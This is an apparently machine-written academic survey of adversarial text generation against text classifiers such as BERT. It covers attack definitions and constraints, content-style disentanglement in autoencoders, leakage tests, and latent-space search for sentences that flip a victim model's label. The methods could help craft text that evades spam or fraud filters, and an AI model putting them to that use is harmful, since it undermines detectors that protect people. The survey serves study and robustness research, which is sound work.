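# Adversarial text generation through disentangled representations and semantic constraints

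## What adversarial text is and how content and style enter it

Adversarial text generation automatically produces texts that a machine-learning model gets wrong but a human reader would have little trouble with. The usual target is a text classifier, a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list, such as positive or negative for a film review. Companies use classifiers to filter spam and detect fraud, so adversarial texts can show how a spammer might get past the filter. They can also show that a model relies on features of a text that should not affect its output.

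Most published attacks make small edits, such as misspelling a word or swapping it for a synonym. Fewer rewrite the whole sentence. In these, a neural network turns the sentence into numbers, ideally with one group for its content and another for its style. The attacker changes the style numbers, and a network generates a new sentence from the result.

### Definition

Let f be the victim model, the classifier under attack, and let x be a text with correct label y that the model classifies correctly, so that f(x) = y. An altered text x′ is an adversarial example if

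f(x′) ≠ y, while y is still the correct label of x′.

*Mind the Style of Text!* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2021) defines it this way. The definition first requires f(x) = y because an error the model was already making would not show the effect of the alteration.

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) use as their victim model BERT, a pre-trained language model that they trained further to classify film reviews by sentiment. The review "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd." advises against the film, so y is negative, and the model predicts negative. When "film" is changed to "films", the model predicts positive. The plural is a little odd, but nobody would read the sentence as praise, so the correct label is still negative and the changed review, x′, is an adversarial example.

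A program can check whether f(x′) ≠ y by running the victim model. Whether y is still correct depends on how competent readers would label x′, and an automatic attack has no readers to consult. Attackers therefore use measurable conditions instead. In *OASIS*, Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026) look for an x′ that changes the victim model's answer, alters at most a share ρ of the words, scores at least τ on an automatic measure of similarity to x, and uses at most B queries to the victim model. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024) includes such conditions in its definition of an adversarial example, which is a misclassified transformation that satisfies "acceptability constraints". None of these conditions guarantees that y is still correct. Attackers use them in the hope that a text which scores as close to the original will keep its label.

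### Why text needs explicit constraints

An attacker can spread a faint disturbance over an image and leave it looking the same to a viewer, because a pixel's brightness can change by an arbitrarily small amount. Words can't be changed so gradually, and Morris and colleagues point out that two different sequences of text are never entirely indistinguishable. Hu, Lee and colleagues (2020) add in *Text Style Transfer* that an arbitrary change to one pixel hardly affects what a viewer perceives, while a random change to one word will probably alter the meaning of the sentence.

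Anyone attacking a text classifier must therefore specify which visible changes are acceptable. Morris and colleagues write this as a goal function, which is true when the victim model gives the answer the attacker wants, together with constraints C₁, …, Cₙ, each of which compares x with x′ and returns true or false. An attack succeeds only if the goal and every constraint are true. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (2025) condenses the constraints into one inequality, G(x, x′) ≤ ε, where G measures the distance between the two texts. The formula looks like the one for images, but ε alone guarantees very little for text, because the bound is useful only if G measures what a reader would care about.

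Morris and colleagues sort constraints into four kinds and illustrate them with altered versions of Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

| Constraint | What it requires | A version that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantics | x′ keeps the meaning of x | Shall I compare thee to a winter's day? |
| Grammaticality | x′ is no less grammatical than x | Shall I compares thee to a summer's day? |
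| Overlap | x′ shares most of its characters with x | Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day? |
| Non-suspicion | x′ does not look altered | Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day? |

A common measure of overlap is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. The "gonna" line keeps the meaning and the grammar, but it mixes two periods of English, and a reader may suspect tampering. Suspicion matters more in some settings than in others. People who download an illegally shared PDF may know that the uploader altered it and not care, as long as its meaning is unchanged.

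Attacks that swap words for synonyms, or that insert and remove words, generally aim at all four. Misspelling attacks give up grammaticality, and paraphrase attacks give up overlap, because a good paraphrase may share few characters with its source. Nearly every method that regenerates a sentence also gives up overlap, which is a serious loss. If an attacker changes one word in twenty, there is at least a crude limit on how much of the text can change in meaning. A regenerated sentence has no such limit, so the attack has to rely on the semantic constraint to preserve the meaning.

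### Levels of change and access to the model

Character-level attacks alter spelling, as in "5umm3r". *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) excludes them because people notice them easily and a spelling checker can often undo them. Word-level attacks replace, insert or delete words. In an example from *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a software library for running such attacks, changing "perfect performance" to "spotless performance" flips the victim model's prediction from positive to negative. Sentence-level attacks rewrite the whole sentence. *destroR* (2025), a benchmark for Bangla text classifiers, includes a word-swapping attack and two sentence-level attacks, paraphrase and back-translation (translating a text into another language and back). A rewritten sentence need not contain any single word that reveals the attack, but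 the attacker has less control over what changes.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker can see. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the victim model's weights and can compute gradients, which indicate how much changing a given letter or word would increase the model's error. A black-box attack uses only the model's outputs. These may include a confidence score, which lets the attacker see that a change has lowered it, say from 99 to 70 per cent, and try more changes like it. In the stricter hard-label setting, which Chen and colleagues study, the attacker sees only the predicted label. Sentence rewriting suits black-box access because a generator can write many candidates without the victim model, and the attacker can then submit them one at a time, as Qi and colleagues do.

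### Encoder, decoder and latent vector

*TextAttack* divides an attack into four parts: a goal function, constraints, a transformation that proposes altered texts, and a search method that chooses among them. Methods based on content and style change the transformation most, because they edit a numerical summary of the sentence instead of its words.

An encoder is a neural network that reads a sentence and outputs a fixed-length list of numbers, the latent vector h. A decoder is a second network that generates a sentence from h, choosing each word based on h and the words it has already written. Engineers train the two together to reproduce the input, which encourages the encoder to store in h the information the decoder needs. Working with h is attractive for text because h is continuous, while words are discrete. *Style Transfer from Non-Parallel Text by Cross-Alignment* (2017) gives this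 as the reason for working in the latent space, because images can be adjusted directly but language cannot. However, a small change in h may still produce a large change in the decoded sentence, so working in the latent space does not make imperceptible noise possible for text.

John, Bahuleyan and colleagues (2018), in *Disentangled Representation Learning for Non-Parallel Text Style Transfer*, divide the vector into two parts,

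h = [s; c],

where s is meant to hold the style, c the content, and the semicolon means that one list of numbers follows the other. To restyle a sentence they encode it, keep c and discard s. They then average the style vectors of all training sentences in the desired style, put this average ŝ in the place of s, and decode [ŝ; c]. Their purpose was style transfer, the rewriting of a text in another style with its content intact, and they had no victim model in view. Adding one turns the procedure into an attack: decode [s′; c] for various s′, submit each resulting sentence to the victim model, and stop when the answer is wrong.

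All of this assumes that s and c hold different information. Researchers call such a representation disentangled. *Multiple-Attribute Text Style Transfer* (2018) defines a latent vector as disentangled from an attribute if the attribute cannot be recovered from the vector, which can be tested with a classifier. If any classifier can recover the style from c, then c contains style, but one classifier's failure doesn't prove that c is free of style, because that classifier may have been too weak.

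If style leaks into c, the decoder receives conflicting style information and may produce a sentence too close to the original, in which case the attack probably fails. Content leaking into s is worse, because replacing s then removes part of the message, and the victim model may change its answer because the meaning has changed.

### What counts as style

*From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (Troiano, Velutharambath and Klinger, 2021) describes content as what someone conveys and style as how they convey it. For example, Hu and colleagues compare "let's hang out on Sunday afternoon!" with "We will arrange a meeting on Sunday afternoon.", which express much the same plan in different registers. Linguists count word choice, sentence structure and figurative language as style. Hu and colleagues observe that work on style transfer tends to be driven by data, and "style" there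 can mean any attribute that has a labelled collection of texts, including formality, the writer's gender, political slant and, very often, sentiment.

Sentiment is hard to classify as style. John and colleagues treat it as the style in their experiments but concede that their field defines style vaguely. Troiano and colleagues include it in their survey only for convenience, and argue that if changing an attribute means losing content, that attribute is not a proper goal for style transfer.

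Whether sentiment counts as style or content may be only a matter of terminology for someone building a rewriting tool, but it determines whether an attack on a sentiment classifier is valid. Suppose the original text is "The soup was wonderful", with the correct label y = positive. If the attack keeps the "content" and flips the "style", the decoder writes x′, "The soup was awful". The classifier labels x′ negative, so f(x′) ≠ y. But negative is now the correct label, so x′ is not an adversarial example.

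An attack therefore needs an attribute that can vary without changing the label. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *CAT-Gen*, attack a sentiment classifier by changing the category of the product under review, reasoning that people can like or dislike a book as well as a kitchen knife. Qi and colleagues use style in the narrower, linguistic sense and argue that it is irrelevant to most language-processing tasks. *A Survey of Text Style Transfer* (2024) makes the same observation when it explains how style transfer came to be used for attacks. Whether an attribute is irrelevant depends on the task. Product category, for example, is irrelevant to sentiment but is the label itself when a classifier sorts reviews by department.

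Content and style can be correlated in the data even when they are defined as independent. Hu and colleagues give the example of restaurant reviews, where a review that mentions pizza is likely to be favourable because most people love pizza. A network that learns from such reviews is likely to store a little of the sentiment along with the topic, so changing the topic may also shift the sentiment.

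### Keeping the meaning and keeping the label

The definition requires only that the label stay the same. Many attacks are also claimed to preserve the meaning, but a text can keep its label while its meaning changes. In one example from Wang and colleagues, a favourable review of a knife becomes a review of a phone case, and the victim model's prediction changes from positive to negative. The meaning has changed, since the new text is about a different object. The attack is intended to preserve the label, and the method assumes that it does. Even that is debatable here, because "only switched because" in the original becomes "only problem because", which introduces a complaint.

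An edit can also change the correct label without changing the meaning. Morris and colleagues note that replacing "why" with "wherefore" may do this when a classifier has to tell Modern from Early Modern English. Attacks that alter style therefore can't rely on faithful paraphrase to preserve the correct label when the task is to classify style.

Whether adversarial text must preserve the original's meaning or only its label depends on the use. Someone testing whether product names distract a sentiment model only needs the label to stay the same. Someone trying to get a particular false story past a detector needs to preserve the story's meaning.

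### How researchers score an attack

The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified inputs for which the method finds a text that changes the victim model's answer. After-attack accuracy is the model's accuracy once every successful alteration has replaced its original. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 test texts correctly and an attack succeeds on 720 of them. The attack success rate is 720/900, or 80 per cent, and accuracy falls from 90 to 18 per cent. Success rates from different papers are hard to compare because more texts count as successes when the constraints are looser.

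Perplexity stands in for fluency. For a text of n tokens (words or pieces of words) x₁, …, xₙ, and a language model that gives each token a probability p in view of the tokens before it,

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) ).

A perplexity of 50 means that the text was on average as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. Lower values count as more fluent, though Troiano and colleagues mention an evaluation that penalises very low ones because short, meaningless phrases often score that low. Perplexity also depends on the language model used to compute it. Wang and colleagues used three language models to score their own texts and those of TextFooler, a word-swapping attack. Their own texts had much lower perplexity under two of the models (730 against 1,854 and 869 against 1,805), but TextFooler's had slightly lower perplexity under the third (337 against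 359).

Cosine similarity stands in for sameness of meaning. A sentence encoder turns the two texts into vectors u and v, and the score is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Attacks commonly reject any candidate below a threshold. Chen and colleagues use one similarity module both to reject candidates and to report quality afterwards, so their average cannot fall below the threshold, whatever readers might think of the texts.

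Validity is the share of adversarial texts that, in the judgement of human readers, still have the original's correct label. When Dyrmishi and colleagues had 378 participants label reviews for sentiment, the participants gave the expected label to 71.86 per cent of the texts from nine word-level attacks. They did so for only 88.78 per cent of unaltered reviews, so some of the mismatches on attacked texts reflect ordinary disagreement among readers. Validity also varies by task. For *TCAB* (2022), a large collection of attacks on classifiers, human raters found that the original label still applied to about 81 per cent of attacked texts from abuse-detection datasets, but only about half of those from sentiment datasets.

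A success rate that counts invalid texts overstates how often an attack finds genuine adversarial examples. If an attack succeeds on 90 per cent of inputs and half of the resulting texts are valid, it has found genuine adversarial examples for about 45 per cent of inputs. In the other successes, the victim model changed its answer, but the correct label also changed or became unclear.

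## How an encoder is trained to separate content from style

Making the two halves of the latent vector h = [s; c] hold different information requires extra terms in the training objective. Without them, the autoencoder formed by the encoder and decoder can store the sentiment of a review in either half or spread it over both, because the decoder receives both. John and colleagues use four such terms, and several later methods borrow from their design.

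### The autoencoder

Their encoder is a recurrent neural network, which reads a sentence word by word and updates a list of numbers after each word. A linear transformation of the last list gives h. For a sentence of words x₁, …, xₙ, training minimises

J_AE = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | h, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

which is low when the decoder assigns a high probability to every word of the original. In this deterministic version a sentence always has the same h.

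John and colleagues also built a variational autoencoder. Its encoder outputs a mean and a variance for each number in h, and the decoder works from a random sample of that distribution. The loss becomes

J_AE = −E[log p(x | h)] + λ_KL · KL(q(h | x) ‖ p(h)),

where q(h | x) is the distribution from the encoder, p(h) is a standard normal distribution, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far q departs from p. The weight λ_KL sets how much that departure costs. Because the decoder has to rebuild the sentence from many points around the mean, nearby vectors tend to decode into sensible sentences too. This is useful for style transfer and for attacks, since both feed the decoder combinations of s and c that no real sentence produced.

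### Two losses for style and two for content

Every training sentence has a style label, which in these experiments is its sentiment. A small classifier takes s and outputs a probability for each label. Its loss, J_mul(s), is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label. John and colleagues train both the classifier and the encoder to reduce this loss. This puts information about sentiment into s, but c may still contain that information too.

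To remove the copy they add an adversary. This is a second classifier, which predicts the sentiment label from c, and it has nothing to do with an attack on a victim model. They first train the adversary without changing the encoder. Then they hold the adversary fixed and adjust the encoder to maximise the entropy of the adversary's output,

J_adv(s) = −Σ_l y_l log y_l,

where y_l is the probability that the adversary gives to label l. Entropy measures uncertainty. With two labels it is 0.33 for an output of 90 and 10 per cent, and it reaches its maximum of 0.69 at 50 and 50. Some other methods maximise the adversary's error instead. John and colleagues chose entropy because it extends easily to many categories. It has another advantage, which is that an adversary that is confidently wrong still reveals the label to anyone who reverses its answers.

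Content has no labels, so John and colleagues approximate it by a bag of words, which records each word's share of the sentence and ignores word order. They leave out stopwords, such as "the" and "of", and words from a published list of sentiment terms. From "The soup was wonderful", only "soup" would remain. The same two losses then apply with the vectors swapped. A classifier predicts the bag of words from c, with loss J_mul(c). An adversary predicts it from s, and the encoder maximises the entropy of the adversary's prediction, J_adv(c).

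J_mul(c) requires the content words to be in c, whereas the autoencoder can reproduce all the words equally well if s holds the content words. The bag of words is a crude approximation of content. "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" have the same bag, so of all these losses only the reconstruction loss depends on who bit whom.

The overall objective, which training minimises, is

J = J_AE + λ₁J_mul(s) − λ₂J_adv(s) + λ₃J_mul(c) − λ₄J_adv(c).

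After a search on validation data, John and colleagues set the four weights to 10, 1, 3 and 0.03. They give s only 8 numbers and c 128, but they do not rely on the small size of s to keep content out of it. For each small batch of sentences, training goes through three steps:

1. Update the style adversary so that it predicts sentiment from c more accurately.
2. Update the content adversary so that it predicts the bag of words from s more accurately.
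3. Hold both adversaries fixed, and update the encoder, the decoder and the two cooperating classifiers to reduce J.

To restyle a sentence, the trained model replaces s with ŝ, the average style vector of the target class. This average discards the differences within a class, so every review converted to positive gets the same average degree of approval. An attacker who used only ŝ would also have just one candidate vector per class.

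Romanov, Rumshisky and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Decomposition of Text Representation*, take the style vector from one target sentence instead of using an average. Their model, ADNet, also combines an adversary with a cooperating classifier, but it treats style as continuous, so a sentence can be more or less Shakespearean. They point out that this kind of method assumes the two collections of text express a similar range of meanings. If one collection held children's books and the other scholarly papers, topic alone would identify the collection, and the encoder could defeat the adversary only by removing topic from the content vector.

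### What each vector predicts

John and colleagues trained classifiers to predict sentiment from each vector, using restaurant and business reviews from Yelp and product reviews from Amazon. For the variational version they obtained these accuracies:

| Input to the classifier | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| None (always guess the commoner label) | 60.2% | 51.2% |
| Content vector c | 69.7% | 69.3% |
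| Style vector s | 97.4% | 81.0% |
| Both vectors | 97.4% | 81.0% |

They describe the results for c as slightly better than guessing. That is fair for Yelp, where c adds less than ten points. But on Amazon c adds 18 points and the full vector adds only 30, so the half that should contain no sentiment gives about 60 per cent of the full vector's improvement. The test covers only sentiment, so evidence about content in s has to come from how well the model rewrites sentences.

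John and colleagues ran ablations, training the model without some of its losses. Transfer accuracy is the share of rewritten Yelp sentences that a separate classifier labels with the new sentiment. Word overlap is the number of words that the original and the rewrite share, divided by the number of words in the two combined.

| Losses in use | Transfer accuracy | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder only | 10.6% | 0.472 |
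| With J_mul(s) | 76.7% | 0.331 |
| With J_adv(s) | 78.2% | 0.230 |
| With both style losses | 91.2% | 0.171 |
| With both style and both content losses | 93.4% | 0.473 |

The autoencoder alone hardly ever changes the sentiment, which suggests that s and c do not separate on their own. The two style losses fix this but lose much of the wording, which the content losses restore. When John and colleagues built the bag of words from the full vocabulary, including stopwords and sentiment words, accuracy fell to 82.2 per cent and overlap to 0.344.

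Even the full model loses content. It turned "the food is excellent and the service is exceptional" into "the food was bland and i am not thrilled with this", which no longer mentions the service. Six human raters gave its rewrites an average of 3.73 out of 5 for preserving content.

### Separating syntax from meaning

Sentiment is a poor attribute to vary when the victim model classifies sentiment, since the correct label changes with it. Syntax is more promising because many sentences keep their meaning when restructured, but it is harder to handle because sentence structures do not form a short list of labels.

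Pairs of paraphrases can take the place of labels, as the two sentences share their meaning and often differ in structure. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *A Multi-Task Approach for Disentangling Syntax and Semantics in Sentence Representations*, trained a variational autoencoder called VGVAE on half a million such pairs. Let c now be the vector for meaning and s the vector for syntax. They added three losses to the basic model:

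- **Paraphrase reconstruction.** For paraphrases x₁ and x₂, the decoder has to produce x₁ from s₁ and c₂, and x₂ from s₂ and c₁. This works only if the c vectors carry what the two sentences have in common.
- **Discriminative paraphrase loss.** The cosine similarity of c₁ and c₂ has to exceed the similarity of each to an unrelated sentence by a margin δ. For an unrelated sentence with meaning vector n₁, the first half of the loss is max(0, δ − cos(c₁, c₂) + cos(c₁, n₁)).
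- **Word position loss.** A small network predicts the position of each word from s and the word's own vector, which pushes word order into s.

The test measured how well the similarity between two sentences' vectors correlates with human ratings of how close the sentences are in meaning. The correlation should be high for the content vector c and low for the style vector s.

| Training | Correlation using c | Correlation using s |
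|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 45.5 | 40.8 |
| With word position | 51.5 | 28.1 |
| With discriminative paraphrase loss | 68.4 | 37.8 |
| With paraphrase reconstruction | 67.9 | 29.6 |
| With all three | 72.3 | 20.1 |
| All three, with recurrent networks for syntax and decoding | 72.9 | 11.3 |

In the basic model, the content vector c and the style vector s are nearly interchangeable. The paraphrase losses improve c the most, while the word position and paraphrase reconstruction losses remove the most meaning from s.

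A low score in the last column shows only that s lacks meaning, so the researchers also tested it for syntax. They predicted each sentence's grammatical structure by copying that of the sentence with the nearest vector. Using s scored 38.8 and using c scored 25.3, compared with 19.2 for a random choice and 71.1 for the best possible choice. So s captures more syntax than c, though far from all of it, and c still does better than chance. The researchers do not claim that syntax and meaning can be entirely separated.

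Supervision can also come from parse trees, which show how the words of a sentence group into phrases. Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2019) use them in *Generating Sentences from Disentangled Syntactic and Semantic Spaces*, where an automatic parser supplies a tree for each training sentence. Their model, DSS-VAE, uses s to predict the tree, written out as a sequence of tags, and c to predict the bag of words. As in the design of John and colleagues, adversaries make the opposite predictions, with the tree predicted from c and the bag of words from s.

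Bao and colleagues found a weakness in this arrangement. Even if c held the right words and no syntax, a decoder could rebuild much of the sentence by arranging the words in a likely order, and would have little need for s. They therefore added an adversarial reconstruction loss, which penalises the encoder when an extra decoder can reproduce the whole sentence from s alone or from c alone.

One test of the model used 1,000 pairs of sentences with different meanings, combining the syntax vector of one with the meaning vector of the other. The output should share more words with the meaning source and have a syntax tree closer to that of the syntax source. For a plain autoencoder with its vector cut in two, the output scored only 0.13 points higher on BLEU, a 0–100 measure of shared word sequences, against the meaning source than against the syntax source. The style-transfer losses raised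 the difference to 5.92, and adversarial reconstruction on both vectors raised it to 7.59. The corresponding difference in tree distance rose from 0.63 to 24.71 and then 30.85.

In one case the model combined "There is an apple on the table." with "The airplane is in the sky." and produced "There is a airplane in the sky." Grafting works less well between incompatible sentences, such as Bao and colleagues' example of one with five words and one with fifty. An attacker therefore can't expect the content to fit a randomly chosen syntax vector.

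*Disentangling Semantics and Syntax in Sentence Embeddings with Pre-trained Language Models* (Huang, Huang and Chang, 2021) introduces ParaBART, which uses both paraphrases and syntax trees. One encoder reads the source sentence, and another receives only the tree of the target paraphrase, with the words removed, so the syntax vectors contain no words. The decoder writes the paraphrase from the two encoders' outputs. Since the tree already provides the new structure, the sentence encoder has less need to record the source sentence's structure, and an adversary on the sentence vector further discourages it from doing so.

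Huang and colleagues then trained new classifiers to recover syntax from the sentence vectors. Given vectors from BART, the language model they started from, a classifier detected swapped neighbouring words 90.5 per cent of the time. Training on paraphrases alone reduced this to 83.3 per cent, adding the trees reduced it to 75.4, and adding the adversary reduced it to 72.4, so the trees had a larger effect than the adversary. Guessing would be right about 50 per cent of the time, so the vectors still contain a good deal of information about word order.

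### Why fooling one adversary is not enough

If the adversary's accuracy falls to chance during training, the encoder appears to have removed the style. *Multiple-Attribute Text Style Transfer* reports a direct test of this inference. The researchers trained an autoencoder on reviews with an adversary that predicted sentiment from the latent vector. They then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, with the same architecture as the adversary, on the vectors the encoder produced.

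| Weight of the adversarial loss | Adversary during training | Fresh classifier afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.45% | 93.8% |
| 0.03 | 61.16% | 93.5% |
| 1 | 52.75% | 86.1% |
| 10 | 51.89% | 85.2% |

At a weight of 0.03, the adversary had lost most of its accuracy, but the fresh classifier could still predict sentiment from the vectors almost as well as it could with no adversary. Even at the highest weight, where the adversary's accuracy was close to chance, the fresh classifier was 85.2 per cent accurate, compared with 97.7 per cent for a classifier given the original reviews.

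The simple adversary of John and colleagues shows how this can happen. It is a single linear layer, so with two labels its output depends on one number, a·c + b, where a and b come from its weights. It gives each label a probability of exactly 50% whenever a·c + b = 0. If c has 128 numbers, the vectors that satisfy this equation fill a 127-dimensional space, and positive and negative sentences can occupy separate regions of it. The adversary would then be at maximum entropy, but a classifier with a different a could still tell the two groups apart. During training the adversary updates its weights, but the encoder changes again in response, so the adversary is always fitting vectors that keep changing, while the fresh classifier is trained on vectors that stay fixed. The same argument holds for a deeper adversary, except that the vectors with a 50% output lie on a curved surface instead of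 a flat one.

Information theory gives a more general reason. Let S be the style label, H(S) its entropy, and L the average cross-entropy loss of some classifier that predicts S from c. The mutual information I(S; c), which is the amount that c reveals about S, satisfies

I(S; c) ≥ H(S) − L.

If a classifier predicts style well, its L is low, which proves that c contains information about style. When the classifier performs at chance, the right-hand side is zero or less, so the inequality allows c to contain any amount of information about style, from none to all of it.

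Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, also found that a fresh classifier could recover information the adversary missed. They trained encoders for tasks such as predicting the sentiment of tweets, and used an adversary to remove a proxy for the author's race. In one case the adversary's accuracy was 49.0 per cent, but a fresh classifier of the same architecture reached 56.0 per cent on the same data and 59.7 per cent on new tweets. Adversarial training did remove some of the information, since a classifier reached 64.5 per cent without it. Larger adversaries, heavier weights and several adversaries at once all removed more, but none removed everything.

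The leak here is much smaller than the one in the review experiment. One likely reason is that encoding the exact sentiment words helps an autoencoder reproduce a sentence, while encoding the author's race does little to help a classifier predict sentiment.

John and colleagues also tested c by training classifiers on the latent vectors, which gives better evidence than an adversary's failure to predict style. Their c reveals far less about style than the vectors in *Multiple-Attribute Text Style Transfer* do. But the 69.3 per cent accuracy on Amazon is only a lower limit on how well style can be predicted from c.

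### What labels add

All of these methods depend on labels, paraphrases or parse trees. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that disentanglement requires either this kind of help or assumptions built into the model and the data. They showed that if data come from d > 1 independent factors z₁, …, z_d, with density p(z) = Πᵢ p(zᵢ), there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f such that f(z) has the same distribution as z, but every component of f(z) depends on every component of z almost everywhere.

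Two factors are enough for an example. Let z₁ and z₂ be independent standard normal variables, and suppose that z₁ is style and z₂ is content. Define

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

These are also independent standard normal variables. A decoder that first converts u back to z generates the same sentences with the same probabilities, but changing the style alone changes both u₁ and u₂. Someone who has only the sentences can't tell which pair produced them, so no method that learns from the sentences alone can be sure of finding the disentangled pair.

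Labels can distinguish the two models when the reconstruction loss cannot. If z₁ determines sentiment, u₁ predicts the sentiment labels less well than z₁ does, and u₂ predicts them although it should not, so the style losses of John and colleagues differ between the models. But labels identify only the labelled attribute, and everything else counts as content by default. The theorem also does not guarantee that training with labels will succeed, and the leakage tests show that it does not always do so.

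The theorem covers independent factors, although Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones. In real reviews the factors are often dependent. If reviews that mention pizza tend to be positive, for example, then a mention of pizza is evidence of sentiment, and an encoder that removed all such evidence would also have to remove the information that the review is about pizza.

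Locatello and colleagues also note that unsupervised separation might still work in practice, because real data may have structure that suitable assumptions can exploit. To test this, they trained more than 12,000 models with six unsupervised methods on seven image datasets. The random starting point and training settings seemed to matter more than which method they used, and they could not identify the well-disentangled models without labels. They did not test text, but there is no obvious reason it would be easier.

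### Rewriting without separation

*Multiple-Attribute Text Style Transfer* argues, after its leakage test, that a rewriting model may not need c to be free of style. The encoder turns a review x with attributes y into a vector z, which may contain anything, including the old sentiment. The decoder receives z and the attributes that the new text should have, and is trained to overwrite the old ones.

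This training doesn't require paired reviews. The model rewrites x with randomly chosen attributes ỹ to get x̃, then encodes x̃ and decodes it with the original attributes y. Training increases the probability of recovering x. The researchers call this back-translation, though it changes the attributes rather than the language. A second loss trains the model to restore sentences after some of their words are dropped or shuffled.

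When the researchers added an adversary to this model, the accuracy of the attribute change went from 87 to 86 per cent, and the BLEU overlap with the input fell from 54.5 to 45.5. At least in this model, training for disentanglement preserved less of the original wording without improving control over the attribute.

Wang, Hua and Wan (2019), in *Controllable Unsupervised Text Attribute Transfer via Editing Entangled Latent Representation*, go further and edit the mixed vector directly. They train an autoencoder, and then separately a classifier C that predicts an attribute from the latent vector z. To give a text the attribute y′ they look for the vector z* closest to z for which C(z*) = y′. They approximate it with gradient steps,

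z* = z − w ∇_z L(C(z), y′),

where L is the classifier's loss and w the size of the step. The gradient changes the vector and leaves the weights of the networks alone. The algorithm starts with small values of w, shrinks the step after each update, and moves on to larger values if the small ones fail. It stops when C's output is close enough to y′, and the decoder then writes the new sentence.

The size of w controls how much the text changes. With w = 1, the sentence "really good service and food." did not change. With w = 3, it became "very good food but service is terrible!", and with w = 6, it became "very terrible service and food!" On Yelp, a separate classifier found the new sentiment in 95.4 per cent of the rewrites, and human raters gave the rewrites 3.5 out of 5 for content. In some failures, the method only added a useless phrase that matched the target attribute.

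Wang, Hua and Wan took the gradient step from work on adversarial examples, but they want the attribute to change for a reader as well as for the classifier. An attacker could use much the same procedure to change the victim model's answer, but would want the reader's label to stay the same. The mixed vector does not mark which part must stay fixed to preserve that label. The attacker can limit the change only by keeping the edited vector z* close to the original z, which does not guarantee that the meaning survives. A separated vector also lets the attacker hold the content part c fixed, but this helps only to the extent that c actually contains the content.

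### Style embeddings in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still disagree about how completely content and style can be separated. Much of the recent evidence comes from style embeddings, vectors that represent how a text is written. They are useful for identifying authors and detecting machine-written text. Most have no decoder, so they cannot be used on their own to generate adversarial text, but training them involves the same problem of keeping content out of a style vector.

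In *STEB*, Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti (2026) compared 40 models on 96 datasets. The style embeddings among them exclude content in different ways. CISR learns from pairs of texts by one author on different topics, and MSR from texts in which some content words are masked. StyleDistance uses synthetic examples built to separate style from topic. LUAR is trained only to group texts by the same author, so it can rely on an author's favourite topic to match them.

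In one test, a model has to match texts by style. A harder version adds a distractor on the same topic in an unrelated style, which a model that relies on topic will tend to choose. StyleDistance scored 44.0 on these tasks, CISR 33.8 and a version of LUAR 19.8. When the task was to find other texts by the same author, the order reversed, with LUAR scoring 77.6 and StyleDistance 49.6. Rivera Soto and colleagues suggest that models like LUAR may benefit from features that mix content and style. They also think the two may not be fully distinct.

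*Explainable Disentangled Representation Learning for Generalizable Authorship Attribution* (2026) argues that a single encoder typically mixes style with content and leaves traces of topic, and proposes separate encoders with adversarial training. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025) calls it an open question whether style and content can be separated at all. It cites a study by Mikros and Argiri, which found that many features that are topic-neutral in theory correlate with topic.

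*Consistent yet Contextual* (2026), however, compares six embeddings and finds a near-perfect correlation between SADIRI and StyleDistance, whose training aims to make it independent of content. The paper infers that style, not topic, organises the main directions of variation in SADIRI. This is encouraging, but a vector can vary mostly with style and still contain enough information about topic for a classifier to recover it.

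Wibisono and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, avoid the need for a general definition of content by letting the user define it for each application. Their main example is a university course description that an instructor rewrites to attract more students. The topic and prerequisites must stay the same, but anything else that varies between descriptions can change. An attacker could likewise define content as whatever determines the correct label, but would still have to check that the encoder preserves it.

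## Searching for adversarial sentences in a continuous representation

An attacker can use an autoencoder without separating content from style. The attacker encodes a sentence, changes the whole latent vector, decodes the result and checks whether the victim model's output has changed. The only safeguard for the sentence's meaning is a limit on how far the vector moves. Separating content from style justifies the extra training only if it works better than this method.

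### The nearest code that changes the answer

Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, built the best-known attack of this kind, for both images and text. It uses two networks. The generator G turns a vector z into a sample, and the inverter I turns a sample back into a vector. They trained G as a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a third network, the critic, learns to tell generated samples from real ones while G learns to make them harder to tell apart. They then trained the inverter to minimise

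E‖G(I(x)) − x‖ + λ · E[L(z, I(G(z)))].

The first term is small when a real sample survives inversion and generation. The second is small when a random vector survives generation and inversion, with L measuring the difference. Their adversarial example for an input x is

x* = G(z*), where z* minimises ‖z̃ − I(x)‖ over all z̃ such that f(G(z̃)) ≠ f(x).

x* is the decoded form of the nearest code that changes the victim model's output. It should look natural because G has learned to imitate real data, and it should resemble x because its code is as close to x's as possible.

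This definition does not use the correct label y, so the attack can run on unlabelled data. It also means the victim model's new answer could be right. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a small enough change leaves a sample in its original class.

The text version of the method adds an adversarially regularised autoencoder, because a GAN is hard to train on discrete words. The encoder compresses a sentence into 300 numbers, and the decoder writes a sentence from them. The generator produces these 300 numbers from a vector z of 100 numbers, and the search takes place among the z vectors. The encoder and inverter therefore convert a sentence into a z vector before the search, and the generator and decoder turn each candidate back into a sentence.

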